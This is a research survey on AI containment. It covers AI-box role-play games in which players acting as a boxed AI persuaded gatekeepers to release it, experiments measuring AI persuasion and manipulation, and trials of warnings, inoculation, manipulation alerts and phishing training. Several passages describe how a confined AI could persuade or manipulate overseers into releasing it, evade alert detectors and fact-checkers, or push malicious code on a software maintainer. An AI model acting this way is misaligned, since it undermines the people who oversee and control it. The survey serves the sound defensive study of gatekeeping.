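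SoundLogic later said that the release had not been right, and described going through a phase of wanting to let the AI out. Yudkowsky had predicted this change of will. The change was temporary, so a rule that made SoundLogic wait a few days before acting might have prevented the release. SoundLogic also expected to handle such pressure better in future, which is some reason to think that practice games could train gatekeepers.

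Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to commit in advance to refusing to release the AI, whatever happens. He also recommends asking questions instead of answering them, giving half-hearted replies to difficult points, and suppressing any sympathy for the AI. He thinks a gatekeeper who takes these precautions should nearly always win.

Deciding in advance to refuse is not always enough. pinkgothic's gatekeeper had said beforehand that he would keep the AI in the box by any means, and he put the AI player's chance of winning at 0%. He planned to keep asking questions until time ran out, and this worked for about two hours. Then he began to discuss whether it was right to confine the AI, and he later blamed his defeat on becoming absorbed in that question. Tuxedage's anonymous opponent nearly lost in a similar way. He had planned to steer the conversation towards things he would not take seriously,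 but Tuxedage found a way to make him care about the discussion. Double's gatekeeper refused even to answer a harmless-looking question that might have helped the AI player.

A commitment to refuse therefore seems to work best when the gatekeeper doesn't weigh the arguments at all. That does no harm in a game, but a laboratory also needs its gatekeeper to approve good requests.

Some of the winning gatekeepers had other help. Tuxedage's anonymous opponent had read his earlier reports and recognised one of his techniques just in time. The opponent thought there was a large chance he would otherwise have given in. Another gatekeeper, Alexei, had persuaded Tuxedage to let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the story, so if the AI claimed that people were dying because of the delay, Alexei could reply that nobody was. He believed he would have lost under the usual rules. Having a source of facts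 that the AI did not control may have protected him more than his determination did.

Alexei also had to leave when the time was up, and Tuxedage thinks he would have won if the conversation had continued. The gatekeepers who faced pinkgothic and Ra both gave in after the agreed time had passed, so they would have won if they had stopped on schedule. Tuxedage's first opponent withstood him for six hours, so long games don't always end in release. But stopping at a fixed time is easier for a gatekeeper than continuing to resist.

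### How much the games prove

The people playing the AI had no superhuman ability to predict or persuade anyone, and most had only a few hours. They could not reward or harm anyone outside the story. Datawitch argues that a superintelligence would have far more knowledge and time, and asks readers to imagine playing the game for eight hours a day as a job. If people can sometimes win despite these limits, it would be reckless to assume that a superintelligence could not.

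The games are also evidence against trusting a gatekeeper's confidence, so a laboratory should not choose its gatekeepers by how sure they are of resisting. Datawitch was certain of winning, and SoundLogic gave Tuxedage at most a 10% chance of winning. Alexei and another, anonymous opponent gave Tuxedage 2% or less, and both thought afterwards that they had come close to losing.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the players know releasing a pretend AI harms nobody, an objection several of Datawitch's readers raised. A gatekeeper may give in out of curiosity or kindness to an opponent who has worked hard, or because the story seems to call for it. Role-players may be especially prone to this. pinkgothic had often enjoyed letting characters lose, and thought the gatekeeper's immersion in his own part had made it hard for him to step outside the story.

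Fictional stakes can favour the gatekeeper too. When a real AI offers a cure, people may die if the gatekeeper refuses it, and that will weigh on the gatekeeper. In the game the cure doesn't exist, so a gatekeeper who remembers this can easily refuse it. Fear of a real catastrophe should strengthen people's resistance, but a real chance to save a dying relative could weaken it, so we don't know whether real stakes would make people more or less likely to refuse.

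Together, the games show that even a determined person can give in to persuasion by text. They don't show that a superintelligence would always win, and they provide very little evidence about gatekeepers who have training, colleagues and the right to end the conversation.

### The dispute over secrecy

Yudkowsky kept his methods secret because he expected readers of a transcript to say that the argument would never have worked on them. They would then feel immune, although a different approach might have persuaded them. People who know only that someone like themselves gave in can't dismiss the result so easily. He also did not want to have to defeat each new sceptic.

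Critics reply that a secret game is poor evidence that anything happened. One of Datawitch's readers pointed out that a gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or agreed to announce a release so that people would take AI risk more seriously. The AI player could use the second reason as an argument during the game. A player who accepted it would be releasing the AI to help a real-world cause, a reason that would not apply to a real gatekeeper. Outright collusion is a less convincing explanation of Yudkowsky's wins, because he later risked his reputation in two more games and lost both.

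pinkgothic's transcript provoked both of the expected reactions. One reader said that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did, just as Yudkowsky had predicted, but still thought it showed what would happen with a real boxed AI. Another was baffled by the result but, unlike with the secret games, accepted that it was genuine. A transcript also lets people find faults. A reviewer whom pinkgothic consulted noticed that the players had agreed on a backstory in which competent engineers built the AI, and thought this might have made the gatekeeper more trusting. pinkgothic had assumed that Yudkowsky would oppose publication, but learned from him that this was wrong.

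Players also have ordinary reasons for privacy. The conversations can become very personal, and one of the 2024 players thought theirs would have gone differently if they had expected others to read it. Another reader added that a gatekeeper who expects publication has a strong incentive not to look foolish. This is a good reason to doubt that secret games resemble real containment, because a laboratory would record every word and the gatekeeper would know that colleagues might read the transcript.

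A neutral reader can resolve part of the dispute by checking the log and reporting only whether the players kept to the rules. Tuxedage asked his previous gatekeeper to do this for his win over SoundLogic, and Alexei later checked the log of the game against the anonymous player. Some readers remained unconvinced. One commenter on Tuxedage's *AI Box Experiment Update #3* leaned towards thinking it was all fiction, because they could not imagine a text conversation between strangers causing such distress.

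### The missing controlled experiment

Nobody appears to have published a controlled version of the game with a language model as the AI. In such an experiment, researchers would recruit gatekeepers who had not volunteered to prove a point, and randomly assign some of them to receive training. Gatekeepers who released the AI would lose something they cared about, and the researchers would report every game. They could publish some transcripts and still test the same model on new people.

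The distress that players describe may be one obstacle to studying these games. After their game, Tuxedage spent almost as long looking after SoundLogic as he had spent playing, and he took days to recover from his own loss to Alexei. A study that allowed the same tactics would have trouble getting past an ethics board, but banning them would remove the pressure that some gatekeepers gave in to.

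## Experiments on how far AI can move people

Researchers have run large controlled experiments to measure how much a conversation with an AI changes what people think, which is a milder question than the one the AI-box game tests. They recruit people from online survey panels, assign them at random to different partners or messages, and report the results for everyone. This avoids the games' tiny samples and selective reporting, but the participants have nothing to guard and no particular reason to resist.

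### AI against skilled human persuaders

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared AI with very good human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to raise the rating. The researchers did not tell them whether this partner was a person or an AI. Afterwards the participants rated the statement again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The difference is a shift in percentage points (pp), the usual measure in this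 field.

The human persuaders came from four groups. The random laypeople were ordinary members of a survey panel. The tournament winners were the best tenth or so of 1,154 laypeople who had competed over four rounds. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues for everyone, had three weeks' notice, and spent about eight paid hours on research. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

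| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The AIs, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, shifted people's views by about 13 points on average, a noticeable change that falls short of conversion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) compares a shift of about 10 points to the change in someone who mildly dislikes beer, chats with the barman, and leaves feeling lukewarm about beer but still preferring wine.

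Some people moved much further than the average. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. The AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten policy issues.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI raised over three times as much extra money as professionals working for a cause they knew well.

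### Why the AI won

The second experiment tested whether training the humans and restricting the AI would close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

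After the coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and used about 54% more factual claims. But their average effect rose by only 1 pp, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over debaters in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 pp before the coaching to 4.1 pp after it. The most persuasive person was a coached debater, whose estimated effect of 9.9 pp was still 4 pp below the AI's average.

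This coaching taught people to persuade, not to resist persuasion, so its results are not evidence against training gatekeepers. They do matter to a laboratory that wants a human adviser to argue against the AI, because an expert who had practised against the AI for a day would probably still be less persuasive than it, at least in a text conversation with a stranger.

Restricting the AI made far more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and began to answer in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

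The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from its *throughput*, the amount of text it produces in a given time. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the restriction. Participants rated the restricted AI lower mainly on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much, and they found it more human. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

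The restriction changed several things at once, so the experiment can't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Even if they did, the researchers could not tell why. Each claim might persuade a little. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

If sheer quantity sways people, gatekeepers could perhaps learn to discount it. But if a long list works because it happens to include the right argument, a more capable AI might pick that argument first and need only a few words. Slowing the AI down would then protect a laboratory much less than the experiment suggests.

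Participants were also poor at judging whether a partner's claims were accurate. Whether they thought the partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). People who heard inaccurate claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as people who heard accurate ones. A gatekeeper should therefore not rely on a feeling that the AI is being honest.

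Knowing the subject helped a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 percentage points among people who knew relatively little about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively much. These figures don't show how far well-informed people moved in total. The difference is some reason to choose gatekeepers who know the field, but it doesn't suggest that their knowledge would make them safe.

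### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

An earlier and larger study had already pointed to the importance of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues.

Talking with an AI moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A gatekeeper who can ask questions and hear replies is therefore more exposed to persuasion than one who reads a single report, although asking questions may also be the best way to find a flaw in a plan.

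Larger models were slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. But size is a poor guide to how persuasive a system will be, because two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same estimated size but different later training were 3.5 percentage points apart.

The researchers also trained some models to persuade. The more successful method used a second AI, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind. For every turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second chose the most promising. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, matching that of a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Between messages, a boxed AI could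 search much more thoroughly for the best reply, if it could predict how its gatekeeper would react.

Supplying facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies the researchers gave the models. It moved people by 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that campaigners favour did worse than the plain instruction. One presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and the other, called deep canvassing, relies on sympathetic, unhurried conversation.

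Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This seems to contradict the fear that an AI would win by studying its gatekeeper's character, but the models were given only the participant's first rating, a short explanation of it, and in some versions nine facts such as age and political party. An AI that had worked with one person every day for months would know far more, and the experiments did not test the effect of that kind of knowledge.

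The more persuasive the AI was, the less accurate its claims tended to be. When the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers ordered one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

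Fact-checking would give a gatekeeper only limited protection. Someone who caught every false statement would still face the true ones, which the AI could select to favour its request. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 percentage points, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, so a checker would pass the other 70% or so.

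### How long the effects last

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a follow-up in September 2026, in which 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same statements again after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

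Such decay matters a great deal in politics, where people may vote months after a conversation, but less in a laboratory, where an approval may be irreversible. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A rule that made gatekeepers wait overnight before deciding might calm them down or give them time to consult someone, but on these figures, waiting alone would not return them to their earlier opinion.

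A gatekeeper would also deal with the AI day after day, whereas all these measurements were taken after one or a few short conversations. Nobody yet knows whether regular repetition would sustain the effect or increase it.

### Manipulation and success

Most of this persuasion took the form of argument, even when the facts were unreliable. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI does better when it manipulates people, that is, when it deceives them or exploits their weaknesses. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

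Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements. Some read cards with one-sided arguments, while the others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push one answer. The researchers told the model not to deceive anyone in half of these conversations and to use manipulative tactics in the rest, such as appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception.

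The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, where the model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy, and both did better than the cards. In the investment studies, both versions also made people more likely than the cards did to stake part of a bonus on their choice, and the manipulative version had no clear advantage. It did better on some other measures. For example, it persuaded more people to switch from one supplement to the other.

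Results varied by tactic. People who heard the AI appeal to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards its position, while those who heard it disparage other people or cast doubt on their surroundings were more likely to. This doesn't prove that guilt backfires, because the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

Learning to recognise guilt, threats and false urgency does not protect a gatekeeper against an AI that stays polite and chooses its facts well. On this evidence, such an AI may be just as successful as one that uses those tactics.

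The results also varied so much by topic and country that Akbulut and colleagues advise developers to test a model in each setting where people will use it. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions sometimes did worse than the cards. None of the topics resembled a decision about whether to release an AI or let it run code.

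### Why so little of this appears outside the laboratory

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for AI's influence on the 2026 American midterm elections and found very little, which is surprising if AI can out-argue world champions. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% kept texting for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand people targeted. None of the five covert foreign campaigns in OpenAI's first report on groups that used its models for propaganda had gained a real audience.

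Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because an advertisement is not a conversation and nobody knows how the party would have done without the ads.

Critics explain this by attention. Experimenters pay people to read long messages full of facts, while a real canvasser has to keep people from shutting the door. Simon thinks persuading someone is much easier than getting them to listen. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 by traditional methods, which makes AI cheaper, but not dramatically. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss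 politics with an AI.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI beats experts in the experiments but considers the experiments contrived. Persuasion in a wider sense includes building relationships, holding a crowd's attention and negotiating over months. Linch guesses that current AI ranks somewhere between an average person and an average professional in this wider sense, and gives more weight to AI's modest record outside the lab than to the experiments.

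This is a convincing objection to predictions about elections, but it is much less reassuring about gatekeepers, because a laboratory pays them to give the AI the attention that voters refuse. The experiments are therefore a fairly good model of a gatekeeper's work, even though the attention they involve may make them a poor model of politics.

Tadepalli also objects that people who volunteer for such studies probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and that they treat the AI as a trustworthy source. A laboratory can choose gatekeepers who hold firm opinions and don't trust the AI.

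An unauthorised experiment tested AI persuasion outside the laboratory, on people who were willing to listen. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post their opinions and invite others to change them. According to Linch, researchers in Zurich secretly entered GPT-4o in these discussions, and it changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the human users. When OpenAI had contractors grade the same model's arguments in a test based on the forum, it outperformed only about 78%. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them proves little. But the accounts in the live experiment also lied in ways few ethics boards would permit, posing, for example, as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. An ethics board wouldn't constrain an AI that was trying to escape, so Linch suspects that laboratory studies understate what existing models could do.

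Gatekeepers also differ from most participants in that they know they are talking to a machine. This knowledge may make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more.

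Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. People who stop objecting aloud also seem to think of fewer objections. Tuxedage's advice to answer difficult points half-heartedly may work for someone who has stopped listening. A gatekeeper who has to read and understand every message might do better to write down what is wrong with each one.

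### From a changed opinion to a forbidden act

A participant who moves from 40 to 53 on a question about housing policy risks nothing, because nobody will hold them to the new rating or ask them to defend it. The donations were real, but they came out of a £1 bonus and went to a well-known children's charity. By contrast, a gatekeeper who releases an AI breaks an explicit rule and may lose their job, quite apart from what the AI does next.

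The experiments also report averages, but a laboratory has to worry about the rare person who gives way completely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gatekeeper would release the AI only after a shift of 60 points, and that individual shifts form a bell curve around an average of 13. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely people differ, is 15 points, about one person in 1,000 moves that far. If it is 25 points, about 30 in 1,000 do. A release is not really a point on an opinion scale, but the example illustrates how two AIs with the same average effect could present very different dangers.

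The researchers also did not choose participants for their firmness, teach them about persuasion, or reward them for holding out. Trained gatekeepers should do better, since even a warning can reduce the effect of a persuasive message. How much better is unknown, because none of the thousands of participants in these experiments were determined gatekeepers, and the AI-box games, which did use determined gatekeepers, had too few of them to support a conclusion.

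In other respects the experiments were easier on people than a gatekeeper's job would be. The AI had about 15 minutes, whereas a gatekeeper might talk to it every day. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), by an AISI researcher, describes longer studies in which people sought an AI's company more and more while enjoying it less. The AIs that tried moderately hard to form a relationship produced the strongest attachment. Attachment is one way a gatekeeper could fail, and an experiment based on a short policy debate can't measure it.

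The models were also far from superintelligent, and some were already old when the results appeared. Larger models were more persuasive, but nobody can confidently extend that trend to a superintelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that limit how far people can be moved, whoever is speaking, but the experiments have not yet shown any such limit.

The evidence bears more directly on small requests than on requests for release. Like the participants, a gatekeeper who has to decide whether a software library is safe or a test is necessary has a mild preference, a persuasive partner and a long list of facts that they can't easily check. A shift of 13 points could turn a doubtful "no" into a "yes". Real attempts to persuade people in such positions have begun. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that during one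 of the institute's own security tests, a model tried to talk the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code.

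## Trials of warning, training and assisting people

Researchers have also tested whether warning people, training them or helping them during a conversation reduces an AI's influence. Large workplace trials have tested training meant to teach staff not to fall for fraudulent emails.

### A warning before the conversation

*Forewarning* means telling people before a conversation that the other party may try to persuade them. In theory, people who recognise an attempt to influence them stop treating what they hear as neutral information, examine it more closely and think of more objections.

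*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic before and after exchanging at least three rounds of messages with an AI instructed to change their minds. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy with either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions.

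Before the conversation, some participants, chosen at random, read a short warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some of them also learned which answer the AI had been told to promote, but this made no measurable difference.

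The effect looks smaller in points than as a percentage. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced this by 2.1 points in the pooled estimate. That is less than half of 8.4 because Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage separately for each topic and style of argument before averaging.

General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, so the warning did not simply turn people against AI. But the AI always argued for one side, so the experiments can't show whether a warned person would also discount a balanced and accurate message. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to future work.

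Anyone who guards a boxed AI already knows that it may try to persuade them, so a laboratory can't expect the same warning to halve the AI's influence again. Gatekeepers start out more like the warned participants, whom the AI still moved. If a warning also halved the 13-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the AI would move people by about 6.5 points, close to the 6.9 points by which professional canvassers moved people who had no warning.

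### Inoculation against manipulation

*Inoculation* adds practice to the warning. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) explains that McGuire thought people need two things to resist persuasion: to feel that their view is open to attack, and to work out answers before the attack comes. A trainer can achieve both by presenting a weak version of an opposing argument and refuting it. Giving people more reasons for what they already believe protects them less.

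Many modern versions of inoculation teach people to recognise techniques instead of particular arguments. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made short videos about five techniques, including false dilemmas, scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language. Each video begins with a warning, explains what is wrong with the technique, and ends with harmless, funny examples, such as an incoherent argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In the online game Bad News, players learn the techniques by producing misinformation themselves.

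In a 2010 meta-analysis, John Banas and Stephen Rains found effects of roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). The average person with such preparation therefore resists persuasion better than about two-thirds of people without it. Komissarov adds that the protection extended to arguments the training had not covered. That would help a gatekeeper, since nobody can list in advance everything a superintelligence might argue.

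Psychologists have argued over whether inoculation improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two critical studies which found that inoculation made people more sceptical of all news, true and false, but no better at telling the two apart.

Supporters of inoculation replied by pooling 33 of their own experiments, with 37,025 participants. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) found that both games and videos helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. This analysis deserves more weight than any single experiment because it is much larger, but it would be more convincing if it had included the critics' data.

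Recognising manipulation is also a different skill from recognising falsehood. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, by Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, reports five studies with 7,286 people. Inoculation taught people to spot emotional manipulation, but they judged the truth of claims better only if the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. This makes sense because both true and false claims can be made in emotional or calm language. A gatekeeper therefore needs to ask whether a claim is true as well as whether the AI is manipulating them.

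The benefits may disappear in more realistic settings. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports that inoculated people engaged less with emotionally manipulative posts when the feed consisted entirely of artificial posts of that kind. Inoculation had no effect when the researchers used real tweets or mixed in posts with other manipulative techniques. A gatekeeper's work would be more like the mixed feed, since most of the AI's messages would probably be ordinary and useful.

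### How fast the protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on how long inoculation against misinformation lasts. In the table, the text refuted a misleading petition about whether scientists agree on climate change, the game was Bad News, and the video taught people to recognise emotionally manipulative language. The effects are in standard deviations.

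| Training | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect |
| Video (largest experiment) | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 |

The text's effect fell by about half in just over a week and then faded more slowly, much as people forget other things they have learned. The results for videos were mixed, and their effect faded sooner in the smaller experiments.

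How long the protection lasted depended mainly on how much people remembered of the training, and much less on how motivated they were to resist. Some participants watched a short *booster* video after nine days. Those whose video went over the technique again kept the full effect at 29 days, while a video that only reminded viewers of the threat did little. A laboratory with a handful of gatekeepers could easily give them a refresher every week or two, and this evidence suggests it should make them recall specific techniques instead of telling them again that the AI is dangerous.

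Maertens and colleagues also suggest that training about a specific claim is easier to remember than training about a general technique. A laboratory could therefore prepare rebuttals to the obvious arguments for releasing the AI, such as that patients will die while the staff deliberate. But an AI that can predict which arguments the gatekeepers have rehearsed would use different ones.

### Alerts during the conversation

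People do not have to remember their training if software points out manipulation as it happens. Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM to do this and tested it on 488 Americans who asked an AI for everyday advice. The AI had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

About half the participants used DISARM. After the AI's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a small tag under it showing whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of the tactic, and the hidden aim it might serve.

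The alerts reduced the shift in people's beliefs towards the AI's aim by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. Most participants did not confront the AI. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives.

However, Smith and colleagues had told the AI to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice, so DISARM did not have to detect anything. They also tried a language model that looked for manipulation in the text alone, but its verdicts hardly agreed with those of human readers, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Even two human readers agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49. The experiment therefore shows how much people might benefit from a perfect detector, but no laboratory has one, and a superintelligence that wanted to get out would not label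 its own tactics.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts from a real manipulation detector. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten fixed points. It might flatter them, favour one brand, or claim a human memory, such as the smell of fresh bread. A separate AI model read the conversation, and when it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and asked the participant to think again.

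The researchers compared five groups of 30 people.

| Help that participants received | Share of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions they followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing a manipulative message themselves | 59.3% |
| Live alerts that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alerts that they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

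Only the dismissible alerts made a statistically significant difference. For example, when the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative, half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who received dismissible alerts. In that group, the detector caught about nine of the ten planned manipulations but also raised about four false alarms per person.

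The experiment had only 30 people in each group, so it can't establish which kind of help is best. But it gives no sign that requiring a written answer makes alerts more effective. This is some evidence against making gatekeepers write down what is wrong with each message, although these participants could write anything and did not have to find a fault. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may take up attention that people need for judging the message.

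People could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the planned manipulations. Those who received dismissible alerts followed fewer suggestions but did not flag noticeably more messages. Gatekeepers who report that the AI has not tried to manipulate them may therefore be wrong, even if they are honest and attentive.

Alerts also give the gatekeeper something new to depend on. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that the monitor is a second layer of persuasion, which someone could use to steer the people it protects, and they want independent auditors to check it. An AI that learned what triggers the alerts could avoid setting them off, and the gatekeeper might take the lack of alerts as a sign of safety. Smith and colleagues also worry that alerts may reassure people that it is safe to keep talking when they should leave.

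### Phishing training at work

*Phishing* is email fraud in which the attacker pretends to be a colleague, a bank or another trusted sender to get the reader to click on a link or give away a password. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations as a test, and anyone who clicks sees a web page about how to spot such emails. This is called *embedded training*. It is a useful comparison for gatekeeping because employees meet the deception during a normal working day, with other things on their minds.

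*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyses an eight-month trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned its staff to five groups and sent everyone one fake phishing email a month, from a set of ten. Employees who fell for an email received different kinds of embedded training in four of the groups and saw only an error page in the fifth.

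The trained groups clicked less often, but the average difference was only 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8% of untrained employees clicked, compared with 12.0% of trained ones. The choice of email affected click rates much more than training did, as these five examples show.

| Subject of the fake email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked (average of four groups) |
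|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut clicks on the login email by about two-thirds but made almost no difference to clicks on the most successful email, which was about vacation policy. An attacker who knew this would send the vacation email. The hospital sent its emails on a fixed plan, so trained employees' average results look better than they would against an attacker trying to find what works.

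The risk also accumulated over repeated emails, as we would expect it to over repeated conversations. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, so many employees who avoided the early emails clicked on later ones.

Part of the explanation is that employees hardly looked at the training. More than half of the visits to the training page lasted less than ten seconds, and they completed the material in fewer than a quarter of cases. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* adds that a third of employees closed the page immediately. Employees who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Those who finished a page of ordinary text tended to do worse later.

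Compulsory training did not clearly help at the hospital either, so a laboratory may gain little by requiring its gatekeepers to finish their training. All hospital employees had to take an annual security course, and those who had taken it recently clicked on phishing links about as often as those who were overdue. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people who had failed at least five phishing tests took an intensive compulsory course and still failed more often than their colleagues afterwards. A laboratory might therefore do better to reject candidates who repeatedly fail tests than to rely on training them.

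*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an earlier trial, run by ETH Zurich and a large company, with an even less encouraging result. Over 15 months, 14,773 employees each received eight simulated phishing emails. Those who were shown a voluntary training page after falling for one were more likely to fall for later emails than those who received no training. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given employees a false sense of security, because they assumed the company's IT department was protecting them.

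Two other measures in the same company worked: a short warning at the top of suspicious emails and a button for reporting them. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion was not significantly better than the short one, just as telling people the AI's aim added nothing in Orchinik and Rand's experiment. Enough employees used the button for the company to detect new attacks within minutes, and they kept using it throughout the trial. Each attack went to many people, so it didn't matter that some were fooled as long as others reported it quickly.

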